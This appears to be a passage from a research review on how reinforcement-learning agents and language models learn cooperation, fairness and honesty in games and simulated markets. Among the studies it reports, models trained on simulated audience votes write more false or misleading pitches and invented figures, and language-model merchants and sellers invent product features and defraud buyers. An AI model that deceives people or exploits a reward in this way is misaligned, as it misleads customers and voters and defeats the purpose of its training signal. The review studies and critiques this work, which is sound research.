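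The 2024 Concordia contest moved the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) explains that participants developed their agents on public scenarios and then had them judged in situations they hadn't seen. An agent had to learn through interaction what counted as cooperation in each one. A fixed dislike of inequality would not be enough, because the agent must first work out what the others gain and lose.

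### Agents that retaliate

An agent can also protect itself by making its cooperation conditional. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted this strategy to games in which cooperation is a long sequence of actions. In training, their agent learns one policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and another that maximises only its own.

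In play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner earned than a cooperative partner would have. Once these gains add up to more than a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 2, and it loses 2 in each round of mutual defection compared with cooperating. Two rounds of punishment are therefore enough if future payoffs count nearly as much as present ones.

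Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation by total reward, but they note that people also care about how it is distributed and that a designer could use a different objective. That objective could be a Fehr–Schmidt utility, which would determine what the agent tries to achieve with a willing partner, while the switching rule would limit what an unwilling partner can take. The agents that Hughes and colleagues trained had to learn both behaviours from a single reward.

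Retaliation may not sustain cooperation when defectors can choose whom to exploit. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 self-interested agents on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When the agents could pick their partners and saw only a partner's last action, also showing them the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors could then single out agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate. When agents saw their partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with identities visible, and no longer differed significantly from the level with identities hidden.

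In the same study, agents paired with random neighbours in a network defected more when the network was denser and any two agents were fewer links apart. An agent in a sparse network repeatedly meets the same few partners, which makes it easier to adapt to them. The agents all learned together, so the results don't show how they would treat a stranger, but they do suggest that whether a generous agent is exploited depends partly on which other agents can recognise it.

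## Players rewarded for moral conduct and human approval

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest began with random behaviour, so they learned everything they did towards one another in training. Language models begin with habits from human text and from earlier training in how to respond to people. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models cooperate too much in standard economic games to be maximising their payoffs, and respond little when the incentives change. The effect of further training on these habits depends on the reward.

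### Training on payoffs alone

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open-source models in three two-player games, rewarding each player only with its own payoffs. The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt never named the game and called the two actions A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it.

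In the second game, two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, and each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player. If the players ask for more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten books, worth 10 each to Ann and 1 each to Bob, and ten balls with the values reversed. If both ask only for what they value more, each earns 100. If Ann asks for everything and Bob doesn't, she gets all the books and half the balls and earns 105, while he earns 50. If both ask for everything, each earns 55. Whatever the other player does, asking for everything earns a player 5 more and reduces the other's earnings by 50.

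In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players have only coins to divide. Each player's private rock-paper-scissors hand determines how much the coins are worth to that player, and the players exchange messages before making proposals.

The training algorithm scores a player's actions by whether that player went on to earn more than in other games with the same random starting conditions. In all three games, average rewards settled at the level that greedy players earn. Training on payoffs removed the models' cooperative habits, even though nobody had asked them to be greedy.

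GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, kept such habits when set to a low level of reasoning. It cooperated too readily, and the greedy agents exploited it.

Piche and colleagues then changed the learning method and left the payoffs alone. Let $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ measure how much better than expected a move at time $t$ turned out for players 1 and 2. Ordinary training strengthens player 1's move according to $A_t^1$. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses

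$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum is positive if the game has been going well for player 1, and training then favours moves that also help player 2. If it has been going badly, training favours moves that hurt player 2. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate.

Agents trained this way had higher combined earnings in all three games than agents trained in the ordinary way. Once trained, an agent also withstood a greedy opponent that kept training against it. The method needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards. Language models can thus learn to cooperate without any human-derived reward, much as the Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma did. But each agent still pursues its own payoffs, so its reward does not discourage it from exploiting a partner who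 cannot retaliate.

### Rewards written from moral theories

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, put the protection into the reward. They trained Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against either a tit-for-tat player or another language model. One reward comes from deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules:

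$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The other reward is the sum of both players' payoffs in the round. It comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone. The researchers also trained models on the agent's own payoffs, and on those payoffs combined with the penalty.

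The rewards have different implications even in this simple game. The table uses the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples and assumes the partner repeats its last move.

| Partner | Agent | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 5 | $-\xi$ |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | 0 |

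The sum differs from the reward of the prosocial agents in Melting Pot only by a factor of two, so defectors can exploit an agent that maximises the sum just as easily.

The penalty is less demanding than the Fehr–Schmidt utility. It applies only when an agent defects on a partner who has just cooperated, regardless of who is ahead. Because it doesn't restrict how an agent treats a defector, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both get the highest possible reward, which is zero. Two agents that always defect against each other also get zero, so the penalty can stop an agent from betraying a cooperator but gives it no reason to end mutual defection.

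Adding the agent's own payoffs to the penalty makes its reward depend on the outcome of the game, but it also makes betrayal worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Defecting against a cooperator brings in 2 more than cooperating, so a penalty of 3 is enough to deter it. If all payoffs were ten times larger, defecting would bring in 20 more and the same penalty would no longer deter it.

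Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward can undo selfish training. They first trained the model on its own payoffs until it developed a selfish strategy, then switched to a moral reward, and report that the model could unlearn the strategy. Together with the results of Piche and colleagues, this suggests that conduct in these games follows the most recent reward quite closely, so selfish training could also undo moral training if it came later.

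### Where the moral training carried over

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has learned to maximise total payoffs behaves the same as one that has learned to print the word for "cooperate", because cooperating always raises the total. The two can behave differently in other games, such as a Stag Hunt in which two cooperators get 4 each, a defector gets 3 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the partner defects, the payoffs add up to 3 when the agent cooperates and 6 when it defects, so a utilitarian agent would defect on a partner it expects to defect.

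Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other two-player games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination, in which both players do best by choosing the action labelled defection. A rule about betrayal is hard to apply to the last two. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones, so which choice counts as "cooperating" is largely a matter of convention. The researchers also swapped the action labels, reordered the payoff tables and reworded the prompts, which helps show whether a model has merely learned a particular word or position.

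They conclude that certain moral strategies learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to several of the other games, which is a narrower claim than that the models had learned a moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test scenarios resemble the training scenarios too closely to show generalisation, and that training on choices alone makes it hard to see how a model arrived at them.

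A later study, *Pedagogical Games*, trained a language model on moral rewards in purely numerical games, without any moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to those games. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind that Tennant and colleagues used. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

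One possible explanation is that an agent can solve a two-player game by reacting to its partner's last move, and that this habit is of little use elsewhere. In a public goods game, an agent has to take account of several players at once. The two kinds of game also differ in other ways, so the contrast between them doesn't confirm this explanation. But the contrast does mean that good conduct in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of good conduct in other settings.

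Imitation can also give a model an explicit moral preference, without reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategies for a self-interested player and for a moral one, then trained models to imitate them. This avoids the trial and error in which an agent may discover an unintended way to score well, but it only works if someone can calculate the right strategy beforehand.

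### Matching approval and maximising it

In the work described so far, researchers wrote the rules that defined moral rewards. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that learn conduct from what people reward. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can either send it or withhold it. People don't always reward the same choice, even on occasions that look the same to the agent.

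Suppose that people reward sending the document 70% of the time and withholding it 30% of the time. If the agent sends with probability $f$, its expected rate of reward is

$$0.7f + 0.3(1-f) = 0.3 + 0.4f.$$

This rises with $f$ up to $f = 1$, so an agent that maximises reward learns to send the document every time, and its behaviour does not reflect the 30%.

The alternative is a policy that counts. If the situation has come up $n$ times and people rewarded sending in $k$ of them, the policy sends with probability

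$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for what the agent assumed before it had any experience. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it starts at 50%. After 70 rewards for sending in 100 occasions, it sends 69.6% of the time. Brennan and colleagues prove that this policy converges to the frequency with which people reward the action, provided that the frequency stays the same and the situation keeps coming up.

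The matching agent makes the rewarded choice on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of occasions, whereas the maximiser does so on 70%. Brennan and colleagues nevertheless defend matching by considering a population of many copies of an agent that all face the same occasion at once. Copies that make the rewarded choice are copied again, and the rest are discarded. If all of them send, the whole population vanishes the first time people reward withholding, which takes 3.3 rounds on average. Brennan and colleagues prove that a population grows fastest in the long run if 70% of its copies send and 30% withhold.

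The argument depends on the copies sharing the risk. If each copy were judged separately by a different user, some would succeed in every round and always sending would be best. Brennan and colleagues calculate an intermediate case in which people reward the task 80% of the time and the copies all get the same outcome in half of the rounds. The best share is then 88%.

People may not want matching. If 30% of documents are confidential and the agent can't tell which, sending documents at random 70% of the time will leak some confidential ones and needlessly withhold some of the rest. An agent that learned to recognise confidential documents would do better than either policy.

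Brennan and colleagues also consider the usual method of training on human comparisons, which penalises the model for drifting from the original. Suppose people prefer sending in 70% of comparisons, the fitted scores reproduce this exactly, and the original model chooses either action half the time. The trained model's odds of sending are then $(7/3)^\gamma$, where a higher $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty. At $\gamma = 1$, it sends 70% of the time, matching people's preferences. At $\gamma = 2$, it sends 84% of the time, and at $\gamma = 5$, nearly 99%. By setting $\gamma$, the developer chooses how far the model moves from matching towards maximising, perhaps without thinking of this as a decision about minority views.

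### New situations

In situations it hasn't met, the counting policy falls back on its initial assumption, which may be a coin toss. Brennan and colleagues therefore study a version that averages over similar situations. They prove that its probability of choosing the task can't exceed the highest frequency it has experienced or assumed, however valuable the task becomes. This limit protects a rule only if the agent recognises that the new situation is similar to others in which people never rewarded breaking the rule.

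They contrast this with a policy that adds the value of the task and the importance of the rule using fixed weights. They also prove that if this policy gives the task any weight, its probability of breaking the rule approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable. The problem with adding a fixed penalty for betrayal to an agent's payoffs is a special case of this result.

The results for neural networks come from simulations. Brennan and colleagues trained small networks in an environment with 144 situations. A formula, rather than people, gave the rewards. It never rewarded the task when the rule was important enough, and otherwise rewarded the task more often the more valuable it was compared with the rule. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded and chose each action as often as they predicted it would be rewarded. Others learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement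 learning algorithm. Networks of each kind trained either on only the newest observation or on their whole history, a method called "replay".

Only the predicting network with full replay came close to the human frequencies. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, as the 70% example would suggest. The next table shows how often each network broke a rule in two tests, in situations where the formula never rewarded doing so. The first test used a task twice as valuable as any in training. The second followed further training in which only completing the task earned a reward.

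| Network | Much more valuable task | After training on the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts, newest observation only | 8% | Over 97% after 3.5 encounters per situation |
| Predicts, full replay | 9% | 12% after 21 encounters |
| REINFORCE, newest observation only | 83% | 100% after 10 encounters |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 69% | 0% after 21 encounters |

In the first test, the REINFORCE networks followed the rule for every task value used in training but mostly broke it for values outside that range. The predicting networks' behaviour hardly changed. Adding an input that marked when the rule was important enough to be absolute raised a predicting network's violations from 8% to 43%. Labelling the cases in which a rule applies therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will extend the rule to new cases.

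### New environments

The second test changed the source of the reward, and memory mattered more here than whether the agent matched or maximised. The REINFORCE network with full replay kept the rule perfectly. It had met each situation about 139 times with the human formula and only 21 times in the new environment, so keeping the rule still had more rewards on record. A maximiser would keep the rule until another action had more reward on record, and might then change abruptly.

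For the counting policy, Brennan and colleagues prove how long the earlier training lasts. If an agent has seen people reward the rule $n_H$ times in a situation, it takes about $n_H$ contrary rewards before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time. The first violation comes much sooner, typically after about

$$\sqrt{2 n_H \ln 2}$$

encounters. With 1,000 earlier rewards for keeping the rule, the policy reverses after 1,000 encounters, but a first violation is more likely than not after 37. If 100 copies run at once, it is likely after about four. An agent that gives recent rewards more weight loses most of this protection. One that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation reverses after seven encounters at most, however long people had trained it.

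The language models that Tennant and colleagues retrained also changed their conduct when the reward changed. It would be useful to know whether their moral training would have lasted through further training on payoffs, and whether mixing old games into that training would have preserved it. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment but have not run it. Training on people's judgements would come first, followed by training on task completion, and then the order would be reversed.

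No people took part in their simulations. The model also assumes that the agent correctly observes which action people reward and can't influence their judgement, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that wins approval by misleading its evaluators.

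## Language models trained to win simulated customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied language models that wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts solely to influence their judges. Another language model, playing the audience, chose between competing messages. After training, the models won more of these contests, but in most comparisons they also wrote more messages that a third model, acting as a fact-checker, flagged as false or harmful.

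### An audience that picks one of two messages

Each message is based on a real text: the description of an electronics product on Amazon, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. El and Zou used 1,024 texts per setting for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the text.

The audience has 20 members, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each has a short biography, and some are film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A member reads two messages, writes down its thoughts and picks one of the messages. Unlike virtual players fitted to recorded human play, the members aren't based on any measurement of how people choose.

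The simulated customers are told that they have found two products and will buy one, but both pitches describe the same item. They never see the original description, so a pitch that invents a feature looks like a pitch for a better product.

### Imitating the winners

El and Zou trained two open models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes two messages about each text, with some reasoning before each one. The audience votes, and training then makes the winning message and its reasoning more likely. If $m_y$ is the winner for text $a$, the training minimises

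$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\big].$$

The second method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 audience members wrote about the two messages. These comments are meant to show which parts of a pitch worked, since a vote only shows which pitch won.

Both methods are supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and the audience's choices only decide which messages the model imitates. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the REINFORCE algorithm would at first do much the same, making winning messages more likely and ignoring losing ones. But it would then have the updated model write new messages for the audience to judge, and repeat this many times. El and Zou made a single pass over their training examples and left reinforcement learning algorithms to future work.

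### Votes won and content flagged

The table shows how often the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50% is a tie. It also shows the percentage of messages that the fact-checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged. "New figures" are numbers that don't appear in the source text.

| Setting and model | Choices won, RFT / TFB | Flagged for | Untrained | RFT | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
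| Sales, Qwen | 50.1 / 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3 / 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4 / 53.0 | New figures | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | | Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2 / 54.9 | New figures | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| | | Populist language | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4 / 57.5 | New figures | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
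| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8 / 52.4 | New figures | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Flagged content rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama on social media, which won more votes while inventing fewer figures. In sales, Qwen with RFT had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation (57%) but gained almost no votes. El and Zou report strong positive correlations between votes and flagged content in eight of ten cases, but each correlation uses at most three data points, one of which is the untrained model.

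The abstract makes the link between the gains and the flagged content seem tighter than the table supports. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with RFT and the second from Llama with TFB. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method. The gains are also measured in percentage points above a tie, while the increases in flagged content are relative to a low starting rate. The 14.0% rise is a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

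For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case invited customers to protect their Garmin Fenix 5X and didn't mention the material. After RFT, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after TFB, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone. Nobody checked the product, so the case may well be silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the model trained with TFB gave the death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

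### Rewarding what the audience cannot check

The training worked as intended for a seller who only wants sales. Customers benefit from choosing a pitch only if it leads them to the product that suits them better, and an invented feature can win their vote without improving the product. If the votes are supposed to represent what customers want, this is reward exploitation. The prompt includes an instruction to stay truthful, but the reward does not depend on truthfulness, so a false claim that the audience believes is rewarded as much as a true one.

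However, flagged claims can explain only a small part of the extra votes. With TFB, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of these extra pitches won every comparison instead of half, Llama's win rate would rise by only 0.16 points, and it rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, Qwen's invented figures on social media explain at most 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. The fact-checker may have missed many false claims, but on these numbers most of the gain came from something else, such as style. El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may favour messages that match its own style.

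*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that language models bidding against each other deceived by default. When they were explicitly allowed to deceive in single-turn bidding, their bids contained more deception but didn't win more often.

### What the fact-checker counted

The fact-checker applied a different test to each kind of content. For misrepresentation, it checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business conduct, which is an odd test of whether the pitch itself matches the product. For disinformation, it checked only for numbers that were missing from the source. It would therefore miss a false claim without a number, such as an invented endorsement, and flag a true number taken from elsewhere. Populist language isn't necessarily false. El and Zou count it as harmful because they think it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but some candidates'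 biographies already contain it.

El and Zou checked the fact-checker by hand on 20 messages for each question. For misrepresentation, it caught eight of ten bad pitches and wrongly flagged none of the ten good ones. It did well on this balanced sample, but bad pitches are rare in the experiment. If it wrongly flagged just one good pitch in 200, more than half of the pitches it flagged for the untrained Qwen model would be false alarms, and ten good pitches are far too few to rule out that error rate. A livelier style after training could also cause more false alarms.

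Each percentage is an average over three runs of the fact-checker. For Llama's sales pitches, the untrained model scored 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, and the model trained with TFB scored 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%. The 14.0% rise in the abstract comes entirely from the first run. The runs don't measure how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they live in a city. The gains in votes were about as large as before, or larger. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again for both models and both methods, by 18% and 19% on average. Most of the other results did not replicate. New figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. New figures in social media posts rose by 77% for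 Qwen with TFB but fell in the other three cases.

The second experiment also shows how noisy the counts are. The audience can't affect a model before training, so the untrained models should score the same in both experiments. Yet the untrained Qwen model put new figures into 1.66% of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, an increase of 63%. For Llama, the two values were 7.78% and 5.86%. Many of the increases that El and Zou attribute to training are smaller than the 63% difference for untrained Qwen.

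Qwen's posts after TFB are the clearest case of more invented figures, at 4.79% with both audiences. But even here the audience's choices may not be the whole cause. If a fraction $p$ of posts contains a new figure and the audience always prefers those posts, the fraction among winners of two-way contests is

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2.$$

Starting from 1.66%, this gives 3.3%, so a model that only imitated the winners could not reach 4.79%. It could if it started from 2.70%, but only if the audience chose the post with the new figure about 90% of the time. The model may have learned a bolder style that tends to include invented figures, or fine-tuning may have made it less accurate regardless of which posts won. Fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen posts would help distinguish these explanations, but El and Zou compare their trained models only with each other and with the untrained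 ones.

### Simulated customers and real ones

El and Zou also tested one trained model with people. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to participants recruited online, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in simulation. The close match is partly luck, because the human result is uncertain by at least three percentage points either way. The uncertainty is probably larger, since the analysis treats all choices as independent although 19 people judged each pair.

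The test supports the claim that the model became more persuasive to people, but it provides little evidence about whether people reward false claims. If about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, only one or two of the 49 would have done so. Participants also spent no money and received no product, and El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media.

Real customers can also buy nothing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in conversations with a sales agent on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where payment records show who eventually bought. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model classified both that message and the customer's real reply. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with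 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers considered buying, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it more resistant overall, but its messages then understated the interest of customers who did buy.

Chen's data come from one platform, and no person checked the classifications. But the problem would be worse in El and Zou's contests, where the audience must pick one of two messages. A pushy pitch that would drive away most customers still earns a full win if the other pitch is slightly worse.

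*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares 1.17 million real answers from three social media platforms with answers that language models wrote for different levels of engagement. When aiming for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, emotion and expressive style were more closely related to engagement. If simulated audiences favour extra claims as the models did, they may reward invented details more than people would, though the study didn't test this directly.

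### Penalties for false claims

A penalty for false claims would change what the training rewards, but El and Zou only suggest it. Suppose an invented feature raises a pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a win is worth 1, and the fact-checker catches 80% of false claims. Lying then raises the expected reward unless the penalty for being caught is at least $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Because flagged claims seem to account for little of the gain in votes, a seller might lose few sales under such a penalty. The model might, however, learn only to satisfy the fact-checker. If the penalty applied only to new numbers, for example, the model could still invent materials and endorsements.

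Another approach, proposed in *RLHS* (2025), is to collect feedback only after simulating both a purchase and its outcome, so that a customer who was promised silicone and got hard plastic can report the difference. El and Zou's setup would suit this because the original product description is available and the audience could read it after choosing. The simulation would still need a rule for features that the description doesn't mention.

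### Markets where sellers have a reputation

Buyers in a repeated market might punish dishonest sellers without a fact-checker. Several studies from 2026 simulate such markets, although none repeats El and Zou's training. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), both sellers and customers were language models. The sellers often defrauded customers over many rounds, and the customers mostly looked at prices and didn't punish fraud enough. Letting customers track a seller's reputation helped only a little.

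*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates 50 rounds of a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while dishonest sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. According to the study, buyers didn't use this difference systematically. But they can't have been entirely fooled, because when nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, those nine took only 10% to 17% of the revenue.

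Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a market in which the platform can't check claims and sees only complaints. Language models acting as merchants wrote product listings based on real catalogues. Even when told to be honest, they invented most of the features they added. Language models acting as buyers preferred a listing with a single invented feature to the honest one at least 80% of the time.

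The platform lowers a seller's reputation $r$ when the complaint rate $D$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, by

$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D - \tau),$$

where $c$ sets the overall severity. The tolerance protects honest sellers, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The factor $1 + \lambda r$ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, whose customers are assumed to be less likely to notice a lie. A lower reputation means fewer sales.

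The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales but, on its own, hardly changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when the program also reminded them, each time their rating fell, to reconsider what might have caused it. With this reminder kept in memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

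These merchants were prompted, not trained, and a formula produced the complaints, so the buyers didn't learn from bad purchases either. Training on sales over many rounds might make the reminder unnecessary, because lost sales would lower the reward directly. Through training, a merchant could also learn how much lying the platform tolerates. If 5% of satisfied customers and 30% of misled ones complain, and the tolerance is 7.5%, a merchant can keep a tenth of its added features false without penalty, since $0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 7.5\%$. The merchants that Yang and colleagues told to exploit the tolerance lied far too much and lost their reputations, but a trained merchant could approach the limit by trial and error.

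## Chat models trained on human ratings in repeated games

El and Zou tested their models on the kind of text they had trained the models to write. Chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude learned from ratings of their answers to many kinds of requests, and researchers have since tested them in economic games that the raters probably never saw. Some of these games last ten rounds and offer two options, while others simulate a year of running a business.

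### A reward for single answers

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train the language model $\pi$, which begins as a copy of a starting model $\pi_0$, to maximise the average over prompts of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when the model often gives responses that the starting model rarely gave. A higher $\beta$ increases the penalty for drifting.

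The best policy for a given prompt multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only possible responses are to cooperate ($C$) or defect ($D$), the odds are

$$\frac{\pi(C|x)}{\pi(D|x)} = \frac{\pi_0(C|x)}{\pi_0(D|x)}\; e^{(r(x,C)-r(x,D))/\beta}.$$

This formula gives the odds of $(7/3)^\gamma$ in the document-sharing example by Brennan and colleagues when $\gamma = 1/\beta$ and the starting model assigns both options equal probability.

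The payoffs of the game don't appear in the formula. Suppose the starting model cooperates 70% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$. If raters like both answers equally, the trained model still cooperates 70% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the cooperative answer, cooperation rises to 95%, and if 60% prefer the uncooperative answer, it falls to 24%. Either preference is plausible, because some raters would reward kindness and others would reward correctly calculating which choice has the higher payoff.

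In a repeated game, the prompt also contains the earlier rounds. Nine rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can play out in $4^9 = 262{,}144$ ways, and the training objective scores the tenth answer separately for each one, without counting how the partner will react. The objective is therefore compatible with constant cooperation, tit-for-tat or permanent retaliation. A model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from training conversations that were mostly about other things.

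Training on human ratings is only one stage in developing a chat model. Developers usually first fine-tune the model to imitate example answers, and many later add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A released model's behaviour could come from any of these stages.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games against one another in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). Each game had two players, two options and ten rounds. The prompt listed the payoffs and earlier moves and called the options F and J. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing before choosing.

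All three models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. Akata and colleagues then paired GPT-4 with a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. Reordering or renaming the options didn't change this, nor did stating the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

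Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving, but it could equally be exploitation. The program cooperates in the last nine rounds whatever the other player does, so with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples, a player who cooperates in those rounds earns 27 points and one who defects earns 45. When the researchers told GPT-4 about the program's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its points. Against a partner that played tit-for-tat, lasting defection would have earned fewer points than cooperation, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart. The models also knew how many rounds there were, and by the standard argument, selfish players who know this should defect from the start.

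Adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, led GPT-4 to resume cooperating in round 3. Its training, the payoffs and the program's moves were the same as before.

The coordination test used the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, in which players who pick different options earn nothing. People often coordinate by taking turns between the two options. The researchers programmed a partner to alternate in this way, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred, but GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern. A player who always picks her favourite against such a partner earns something in only half the rounds.

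GPT-4 could predict its partner's next move, and it coordinated better when prompted to make this prediction before choosing. Predicting a partner's move and acting on the prediction therefore seem to be separate abilities in this model, and a test that measures only choices would not distinguish them.

Prompts can also give a model a persona. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas as altruistic, cooperative, selfish or competitive personas. Cooperation roughly followed the personas, with altruists cooperating most and competitors least. When the partner didn't cooperate, only a later GPT model kept cooperating as an altruist.

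### Reasoning models and public goods

The models that Akata and colleagues tested had to answer immediately. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, began to appear in late 2024. Two studies from 2025 found that these models contributed less to public goods than other models did.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players each give their whole endowment to a shared fund or keep it, and the fund is doubled. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 trials of this game and of a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

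| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but reasoning explains only part of the variation. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, and Claude mostly cooperated even with it. The models in a pair may also differ in other ways. GPT-4o and o1, for example, were trained differently.

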